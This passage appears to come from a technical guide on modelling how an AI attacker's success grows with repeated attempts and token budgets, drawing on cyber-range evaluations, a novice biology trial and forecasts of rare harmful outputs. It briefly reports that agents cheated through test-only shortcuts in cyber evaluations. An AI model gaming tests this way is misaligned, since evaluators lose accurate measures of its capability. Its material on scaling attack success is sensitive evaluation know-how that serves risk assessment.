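Microbial risk models have such ceilings too, since some people are immune. *Quantitative Risk Assessment of Five Foodborne Viruses in Shellfish* models the probability of norovirus infection at dose *x* as 0.722 × (1 − e^(−*x*/1106)), where 1,106 is the average number of virus particles in a clump, so no dose infects more than about 72% of people. The Florida beach study uses nearly the same ceiling but assumes that the particles are all separate, which makes the curve rise at doses about a thousand times lower. Attempts by an AI agent can clump similarly. If the agent follows the same failed plan nearly every time, hundreds of runs may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

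A plateau is hard to tell from a very slow rise. Suppose that 78% of targets are impossible and that each attempt on any of the others succeeds with probability 4.5%. The average success rate is again 1%, and the chance of success after 100 attempts is 22%, the same as for Beta(0.1, 9.9). After 1,000 attempts, the plateau curve is still at 22%, while the beta curve has reached 37%. Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, all eight models in the Pythia family failed every competitive programming problem, with 10,000 attempts at each. A problem with a success rate of one in 100,000 would still produce 10,000 straight failures 90% of the time. A plateau is more credible when there is a reason for it, such as a patched flaw, than when it is just the level at which testing stopped.

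### Effort inside one long attempt

Giving an agent more tokens within a single attempt is a different kind of effort from starting again, because the agent keeps its notes, its partial results and its mistakes. Testers often plot success against the logarithm of the token budget and find something close to a straight line over part of the range:

*g*(*t*) = *c* + *d* × log₁₀(*t*)

Here *g*(*t*) is the probability that one run of *t* tokens succeeds, and *d* is the gain from each tenfold increase in *t*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AISI, 2026) measures the slope over the last doubling of the budget and treats a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase as a sign of levelling off.

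A straight line between success rate and the logarithm of the token budget can come from averaging over tasks. If every task needs a certain number of tokens, and those numbers are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, then each tenfold increase in budget brings the same share of tasks within reach. The true curve for a single target could still be a sudden jump. A straight line will also eventually give probabilities below 0 or above 1. A log-logistic curve, 1/(1 + (*t*₅₀/*t*)^β), avoids this because it flattens at both ends, and it is nearly straight in the middle. Here *t* is the budget, *t*₅₀ is the budget that gives a 50% chance of success, and β sets the steepness.

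### One long run or many restarts

An attacker with a total of *B* tokens can spend them all on one run or divide them among *m* runs of *B*/*m* tokens each. If the restarts are independent, the chance of success on a given target is

1 − (1 − *g*(*B*/*m*))ᵐ

If success arrives at a constant rate λ per token, a run of *t* tokens succeeds with probability *g*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*). An attacker who divides a budget of *B* tokens equally among *m* independent runs then has a 1 − e^(−λ*B*) chance of at least one success, whatever the value of *m*. If the rate changes during a run, it is better to continue while the agent is building on its own progress and restart once it is stuck. In general, the best run length maximises −ln(1 − *g*(*t*))/*t*, the reduction in log failure probability per token.

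Suppose a target never falls within the first 10 million tokens of a run, and each tenfold increase beyond that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. With 100 million tokens in total, one long run succeeds 20% of the time. Two runs of 50 million have a 26% chance of at least one success, and dividing the tokens equally among three or four runs raises that to 28%. Ten runs of 10 million never succeed.

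Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, saw a similar pattern on open-ended programming and research tasks, which have scores rather than a pass mark. They rated the best solution at each budget on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, because the best of ten attempts beats a single further attempt with odds of ten to one. Several agents gained faster than that at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen behind by the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, the agent's gains dropped below the sampling rate at about 38 million tokens. Dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, or odds of about 4.6 to 1, and beat ten short sessions by 355. (The paper's rule is to divide the total budget by the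 crossover point and round down. That would actually give two sessions here, but three did best of the six options tested.)

Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to an approach that becomes increasingly hard to leave. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes much the same pattern in agents that train other models. On the paper's hardest test, the agent solved one more problem with about 14 million extra tokens, a gain within the noise, because it spent them refining its initial strategy.

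The benefit of restarting seems to be shrinking. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long on five benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity. At the full budget, splitting raised the average score on all five. The score rose from 42% to 61% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting began to outperform one long run at about 219,000 tokens on the exam, but only at 23 million or more on the software tasks. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on a set of hard mathematics problems. For attacks that resemble long software projects, one long run is probably the better default, though an analyst with data on both approaches should use whichever gives the higher curve.

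If *g*(*t*) is an average over many targets, putting it directly into the restart formula repeats the error of the fixed-rate form. The analyst should apply the formula to each target, or to each value in a distribution of success rates, and then average the results.

### Half-lives and task length

Another group of models concerns how success falls as the task gets longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measured how long people take on a range of mostly software tasks and then recorded how often agents complete them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or "hazard", for each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent with a half-life of *h* then completes a task of length *L* with probability

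*q* = 2^(−*L*/*h*)

Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. For 99% reliability, it should be about a seventieth as long.

This curve plots success against task length rather than effort, but it can supply the success rate per attempt for an effort-response curve. With a half-life of one hour, an agent completes a five-hour task in 3.1% of attempts, and 100 independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. For a ten-hour task, the rate per attempt is 0.1%, and 100 attempts give about a 9% chance. A modest error in the estimated length of an attack can therefore affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

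A constant hazard fits METR's results poorly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% length was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length, while Ord's model predicts a third. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, replacing it with a Weibull curve, exp(−(*L*/*s*)ᵏ). Here *s* sets the scale, and a *k* below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

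But a mixture of constant hazards also produces a falling hazard, as Ord had noted in a footnote to the first paper. The easily failed tasks drop out early, just as easy targets do under repeated attempts. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot distinguish the two explanations, however precise the data, and proposed using repeated runs of the same task instead. If every task has a constant hazard, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. This holds even when hazards differ between tasks, provided they vary in the same way at every task length.

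In METR's data, pairs of runs generally succeeded together more often than that. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's earlier data release, the evidence was against a level or falling hazard, but in the later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either all runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. For a risk model, this agreement between runs matters more than the dispute about hazards, because it means targets differ a great deal and a second attempt helps less than one would expect from the average score.

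Experiments that directly vary task length give more support to Ord's original idea. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that a constant rate of decline fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the others, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The half-life formula is a reasonable first guess for a target of known length, but it should not replace direct tests on that target.

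### Forms, assumptions and signs of misfit

| Form | Formula | Assumptions | Signs of misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate (exponential) | 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ | Independent attempts; the same success rate on every target | The average curve flattens well short of 100%; some targets fall every time and others never |
| Beta mixture (beta-Poisson) | 1 − Γ(*a* + *b*)Γ(*b* + *n*) / [Γ(*b*)Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*)] | Independent attempts; a constant rate on each target, varying between targets | Later attempts add more than earlier ones; the curve stops rising altogether |
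| Plateau | *s* × [1 − F(*n*)] | A share 1 − *s* of targets is impossible at any effort | Successes keep appearing on targets counted as impossible |
| Log-linear in tokens | *c* + *d* log₁₀(*t*) | Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount | Probabilities below 0 or above 1; a slope that changes with the budget |
| Constant success rate per token | 1 − e^(−λ*t*) | The agent neither builds on its progress nor gets stuck | One long run and several short ones give different results for the same total |
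| Half-life in task length | 2^(−*L*/*h*) | The same chance of failure in every minute of human work | The 80% length is far from a third of the 50% length; success collapses at a critical length |

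## Measuring the curve

A pass rate at one budget gives a single point on the curve, and every form in the table can be fitted to that point. To tell the forms apart, evaluators need to run long attempts and record when each success occurs.

### From long attempts to a curve

The tester first fixes the tasks, the tools, the agent software, the model version and the rule for judging success. They then run each task several times with the largest token budget they can provide and record how many tokens each successful attempt took. These runs also give the success rate at every smaller budget, because an attempt that succeeded at 12 million tokens would have failed under a limit of 10 million and succeeded under a limit of 15 million.

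For *N* attempts, McFadyen and colleagues write the curve as

S(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*ᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ *t*)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, κᵢ is the token count at which it first succeeded, and 1(κᵢ ≤ *t*) is 1 when the budget *t* is at least κᵢ. S(*t*) is the share of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens. The same method works in dollars. Kassianik and colleagues let DeepSeek v4 Flash spend up to $2.10 on each Cybench puzzle, and it solved 86.4% of them. With the same attempts cut off at $0.80, the share solved is 76.1%.

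This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit. Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents about the budget. An agent that is told its limit can plan for it, so a curve from agents that weren't told is probably a little low at the small budgets.

Testers also need to say whether their token counts include "cached" tokens, the text an agent rereads after the provider has already processed and stored it. Agents reread a lot of such text, and some testers leave it out. Liu and colleagues point out that on a logarithmic axis this choice moves a long curve sideways without changing its shape. Feedback has a larger effect. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, sometimes telling them whether each answer was right and sometimes only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with feedback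 and 9 without. AISI's cyber tests always tell the agent whether it has succeeded, which is realistic for attacks where the attacker can see the result.

Evaluators need to check successes for shortcuts that exist only in the test environment, because in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Attempts that end too early

Statisticians call an attempt "censored" if it stops before anyone can see how it would have turned out. An attempt that reaches a limit of 100 million tokens without success is a failure at every budget up to 100 million, and it provides no direct evidence about 200 million. If every attempt has the same limit, S(*t*) needs no correction within that limit. If some attempts stop sooner, for instance because a server crashes, the usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from medical statistics:

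P(*t*) = 1 − Π (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ)

The product runs over each token count, up to *t*, at which an attempt succeeded. At each one, *d*ⱼ is the number of successes and *n*ⱼ is the number of attempts still running just before that count.

Suppose ten attempts each have a limit of 100 million tokens. Three succeed, at 20, 35 and 60 million tokens. A server fault stops one at 30 million, and the other six reach the limit. The table uses an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens. Its last column shows the total spent across all attempts up to each budget, divided by the number of successes by that point.

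| Budget per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million tokens | 10.0% | $40 |
| 35 million | 21.3% | $33 |
| 60 million | 32.5% | $34 |
| 100 million | 32.5% | $50 |

Counting the interrupted attempt as a failure would give 30% at the end, and leaving it out would give 33.3%. The difference is small here, but it would be larger if many attempts crashed.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that interrupted attempts would have done about as well as those that continued. That is reasonable when a server fault ends an attempt, but not when the agent is stuck. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of attempts with feedback succeeded, 21% ended in repetition and 13% ran out of tokens. Some of those that ran out of tokens might have succeeded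 with more. Those that ended in repetition are better counted as failures at larger budgets too, because treating them as censored would assume that a stuck agent was as likely to succeed as the agents that continued. Liu and colleagues instead resumed the same session whenever an agent stopped early, until it had used its whole budget.

Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the leading models complete two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks at the same rate with 50 million. An analyst who takes a success rate from a half-life or similar curve therefore needs to know the token limit used to measure that curve.

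### What larger budgets have revealed

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of how much success testers had been missing because of their usual limits. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the agent acting and seeing the result. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released during that month.

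Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. The study concludes that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow.

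Individual attempts were not very expensive. AISI's most expensive attempt cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per attempt ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. The expense comes from needing many tasks and several attempts at each.

The study recommends choosing a limit by plotting cost per success against the budget and finding the lowest point. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small because almost nothing succeeds, and it rises again when the budget is too large because the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. In the hypothetical table, the lowest point is at 35 million tokens, which is a sensible limit for an attacker who can cheaply start again. A test meant to measure the curve should run well past that point, because stopping there would miss the success at 60 million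 tokens, which is a third of all the successes.

The study covers only cyber tasks. The researchers could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the agent software, and they made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

AISI's July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, extended the work to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. On mathematics and academic questions the gain was about 22%, although the budget for some of them was capped at 5 million tokens. In the technical paper, McFadyen and colleagues found smaller gains on software tasks because they started from the top of the range that published tests already use, which is about 7 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement on software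 tasks had come before that, and larger budgets added only 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 12 on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam.

Cyber tasks showed no such levelling. On AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens.

### The cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent must carry out a whole attack. Ranges are closer than puzzles to the event a risk model covers, but each attempt is long, so testers make few of them.

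The first results came from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate network range. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger token budgets increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau at 100 million tokens. But no attempt completed all 32 steps at any budget, and the best covered about 6 of the 14 hours' work a human expert would need. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

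In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Before these completions, the number of steps completed had been rising with budget and with each new model while the completion rate stayed at zero, so partial progress is worth recording even though it doesn't count as success.

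It is unclear whether the newer checkpoint had reached its limit on The Last Ones. AISI expected performance on the ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. But McFadyen and colleagues found, from five attempts, that this checkpoint's average number of steps had levelled off below the maximum within that budget.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times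 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth attempt (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A test with a five-hour limit would therefore have recorded 0 successes in 12 attempts. Because every attempt eventually succeeded, the final score doesn't show the curve's shape, and the only evidence of it is the time and tokens each success took.

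Three conditions of the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result belongs on a curve for an attacker with an unrestricted model and an unintended foothold in an unmonitored network. A curve for someone using an ordinary account against a defended company would be lower, but these 12 attempts don't show by how much.

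### What ten or twelve attempts can show

A handful of attempts leaves the success rate very uncertain, even under the same conditions as the test. The standard "exact" 95% interval, due to Clopper and Pearson, includes every rate reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would.

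| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap widely. If the checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, their success counts would differ by three or more about 26% of the time. The newer one may well be better, as its success on Cooling Tower suggests, but 6 successes against 3 is weak evidence that the success rate doubled.

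Censoring matters in small samples. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted attempt gives 11 successes in 11 attempts and a lower confidence limit of 72%, while counting it as a failure gives 11 in 12 and a lower limit of 62%.

If the success rate per attempt is uncertain, the rest of the curve is uncertain too. With 3 successes in 10, the chance of at least one success in five further independent attempts on the same network could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%. Narrowing the interval for the success rate per attempt to about 10 percentage points either side of 30% would take around 80 attempts.

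All these intervals describe repeated attempts on one network. They don't cover the difference between that network and the next, which could be much larger. Where a test includes many tasks, the tester has to allow for attempts on the same task tending to succeed or fail together. A common approximation is

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number per task and ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. AISI's 71 puzzles with five attempts each make 355 attempts. If ρ were 0.6, they would be worth about 104 independent ones. For its estimates of task length, AISI instead redraws its data 1,000 times, choosing tasks at random and then attempts within each task, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

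Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate than repeating the same tasks. But some repetition is necessary, because with one attempt per task you can't tell whether a 30% average means that the AI has a 30% chance on every task or that it always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

A band on a published graph may show the full range of results rather than an interval for the average. On AISI's plot of steps completed on The Last Ones, for example, the shading runs from the worst attempt to the best. Such a band can only get wider as testers add attempts, whereas an interval for the average gets narrower.

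### Deciding when to stop testing

Long attempts cost money, so testers would like to stop as soon as they know enough, but doing this informally distorts the result. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and testers stop at the first success, the success rates they report (one divided by the number of attempts) will average about 26%. Giving up after a run of failures biases the estimate downward and can hide a low success rate.

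AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free software tool that applies stopping rules set in advance. During the test, the tool estimates the success rate for each task and each group of tasks, with a range of plausible values around each estimate. It stops testing when that range is narrow enough or when more data no longer change it. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end. The group estimate comes from a hierarchical model, which lets tasks differ in difficulty while using results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. This also lets the model account for some tasks having stopped earlier than others.

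The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. This may be its most useful feature for assessing misuse, since low success rates matter a lot when attackers automate their attempts.

In AISI's trials, optstop cut the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97% without changing the scores much. Those trials used public tests of mathematics, science questions and writing, with 200 items and ten repeats of each, so there were many attempts to cut. AISI says the reduction would be smaller on tests with fewer planned attempts, and a cyber range with ten attempts has almost none to cut. Optstop also controls only the number of attempts, so it doesn't help when a token limit ends each attempt too soon.

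Testers can try the tool on finished data first, then run it in the background without letting it stop anything, and only later give it control. They need to present the tasks in random order, because starting with the easy ones would make the early estimate too high.

### Errors that more attempts do not remove

A narrow interval can still be in the wrong place. The commonest cause is weak elicitation, where the tester gets less out of a model than an attacker would. It usually pushes the curve down, because a capable attacker can copy the tester's set-up and then improve on it. (Novices are an exception, since they may not manage even what the tester did.)

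Ordinary changes to how a model is tested can make a large difference to its score. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, scores rose on all five of their non-cyber benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. They used one simple agent design throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. AISI also used software that summarises an agent's earlier work when its memory fills up. Without such software, an agent may lose track during a long attempt and fail, and the tester could mistake this for the limit of the model's ability.

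Refusals can completely hide a capability. In Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, and so scored 0%. If the attempts are treated as independent, the interval runs from 0% to about 3%. That is a fair estimate of what the testers' own account would get from those prompts, but not of what the model could do for someone it didn't refuse. Whether the zero is an error therefore depends on the attacker type in the specification.

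A tester can check the curve by repeating a sample of the tasks with better agent software or a much larger budget. If the success rate jumps, the original curve was too low, and the size of the jump gives a rough estimate of the error. If it doesn't, the tester has somewhat more reason to trust the curve, though an attacker may still find an improvement the tester missed.

A test can also be too easy to measure anything. AISI's suite of short cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a task length. The limit also allows a fair comparison between models.

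In another field, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once every attempt succeeds at the smallest budget, the data no longer show a slope for the effort-response curve. The tester then needs harder tasks, which take longer to build and run.

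A tester cannot assume that a new model's curve lies above the old one everywhere. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though average scores rose. Testers therefore need to retest a changed model on the tasks that matter to the risk model.

### A trial with novices

All the results so far come from agents run by specialists. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured a different attacker type, the novice, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet together with the leading AI models of mid-2025. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They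 could try each task as often as they liked, so effort in this trial is time in the laboratory.

The trial gives both curves needed to estimate uplift. By the end, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) had completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). AI access might therefore have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

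The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference was not significant, but it should not go into a risk model as zero uplift.

The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues plotted success against time with Kaplan–Meier curves, which can show a gain in speed even where the final rates are close. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures,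 much as the agents on The Last Ones were completing more steps before any of them finished.

Dropouts raise the same question as interrupted attempts. The main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. But the effort-response curve assumes the attacker made the effort, so the 128 people who kept attending are a closer match. Their success rates in cell culture were 80% with AI and 63% without. Selecting people by attendance can undo the benefit of random assignment if AI affects who stays, though here 64 people remained in each group.

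The participants used AI lightly compared with an automated agent. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, just over half of AISI's lowest token limit for one short cyber task. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so tokens would be a poor measure of effort here. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

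The curve should reflect this light use if it describes novices with a four-hour introduction to AI, but for novices with better tools or more practice, the light use makes the estimate too low. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. The laboratory conditions probably make the estimate too high, because the trial supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, whereas someone working alone would have to obtain everything and join the steps together.

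## Extending the curve beyond the tested budget

Attackers as a group make far more attempts than any tester can. A thorough test might include 100 attempts at each task, and a test on a cyber range includes ten or twelve. But people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a million queries a day, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance occurs about once a day. Even a single campaign can involve more attempts than the test did. The specification for The Last Ones allows 450 attempts, while AISI made ten with each version of Mythos Preview. The analyst therefore has to extrapolate the curve beyond the tested number of attempts.

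### From 100 attempts to 10,000

The usual procedure is to fit the spread of success rates across tasks, anchor the curve at the largest tested budget, predict success rates at larger budgets, and check those predictions against results that the fit did not use.

Suppose testers make *n* attempts at each task and count the successes, *k*. If success rates vary between tasks by the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution introduced earlier, the probability of *k* successes on a task is

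C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The maximum-likelihood fit is the pair of values *a* and *b* that makes the product of these probabilities over all the tasks as large as possible. The formula treats a task with no successes in 100 attempts as evidence of a low rate, not as proof that the rate is zero.

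Kazdan and colleagues explain why drawing a line through the measured curve and extending it works badly. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. A power law may also hold only at more attempts than were tested. In their trials, straight lines fitted to logarithms often predicted success rates above 100%. They tested several methods against a record of 10,000 attempts per problem, using far smaller samples to predict success at up to 1,000 attempts. The maximum-likelihood method came closest on programming, mathematics and safeguard tests.

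They also changed how testers divide attempts among problems. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. This helps because the long-run curve depends on the hardest problems. In a simulation where half the problems had a 30% success rate and half were impossible, spreading attempts evenly made the forecast too high because the fit could not separate impossible problems from hard ones.

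For the anchoring step, Feng and colleagues use

failure at *N* = failure at *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

Here *n* is the largest tested number of attempts per target, and *N* is the number at which we want to predict failure. When the number of attempts is large, failure is proportional to *N*^(−*a*), so dividing failure at *N* by failure at *n* cancels the constant, which contains *b*. The curve then passes through the measured point even if the beta distribution fits imperfectly.

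Suppose 100 attempts succeed against 22% of targets and fail against 78%, and the analyst wants the figure for 10,000 attempts. The ratio *n*/*N* is 100/10,000, or 0.01.

- With *a* = 0.1, 0.01^0.1 is 0.63. Failure falls to 49%, so success rises to 51%.
- With *a* = 0.5, 0.01^0.5 is 0.1. Failure falls to 7.8%, so success rises to 92%.

With 20 campaigns a year and $5 million lost per success, as in the earlier example, the expected annual loss is $51 million in the first case and $92 million in the second.

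The formula is nearly exact for *a* = 0.1 here, since the matching curve, Beta(0.1, 9.9), gives 50%. It is less accurate for *a* = 0.5. A beta distribution with that exponent reaches 22% at 100 attempts only if *b* is about 156, and the power law is accurate only when the number of attempts is much larger than *b*. The correction given earlier, which adds *b* + (*a* − 1)/2 to both *n* and *N*, lowers the prediction from 92% to 88%. The prediction for 1,000 attempts falls further, from 75% to 63%. An analyst should therefore compare the fitted *b* with *n* before using the short formula.

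In tests of safeguards, Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline.

Testers can run the same kind of check on their own data. With 100 attempts per task, they can fit the curve to ten, predict the result at 100, and compare. It is best to record the prediction before looking at the result. OpenAI did this on a related problem. It forecast how often a model would misbehave after release by having the model respond to past conversations, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026). The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the researchers fixed their estimates for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from real use. But replaying conversations can't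 measure events too rare to appear in the replay, a weakness that *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes.

### Forecasting rare outcomes across many queries

An attacker who stays with one target is eventually limited by that target's difficulty, so the beta fit depends on the lowest success rates. But when millions of people put different queries to a model, the first harmful outcome is more likely to come from the queries with the highest success rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for predicting those highest rates from a small sample.

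Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test query, the probability *p* that a single answer shows the behaviour in question. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the top scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to find the score that only one query in *N* would exceed. As a result, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in *N*.

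For example, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries has about a 0.2% chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 100,000 has about a 1.7% chance. A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

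Jones and colleagues used the top ten scores from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For requests for dangerous information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It was also more likely to give false reassurance, since it underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

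These forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. They also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which is doubtful when attackers adapt. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed piece of text, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by using importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model in which the behaviour is common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so most outside testers can't use it on commercial models. Angell and colleagues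 also found that innocuous rewording could change a query's probability of producing the behaviour by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast from one set of wordings may be badly wrong for another.

In a risk model, this kind of forecast suits harms that require only one success by anyone. It cannot supply p(*e*, *a*) for an attacker pursuing a particular target, because that attacker cannot switch to whichever target proves easiest.

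### Different tails that fit the same data

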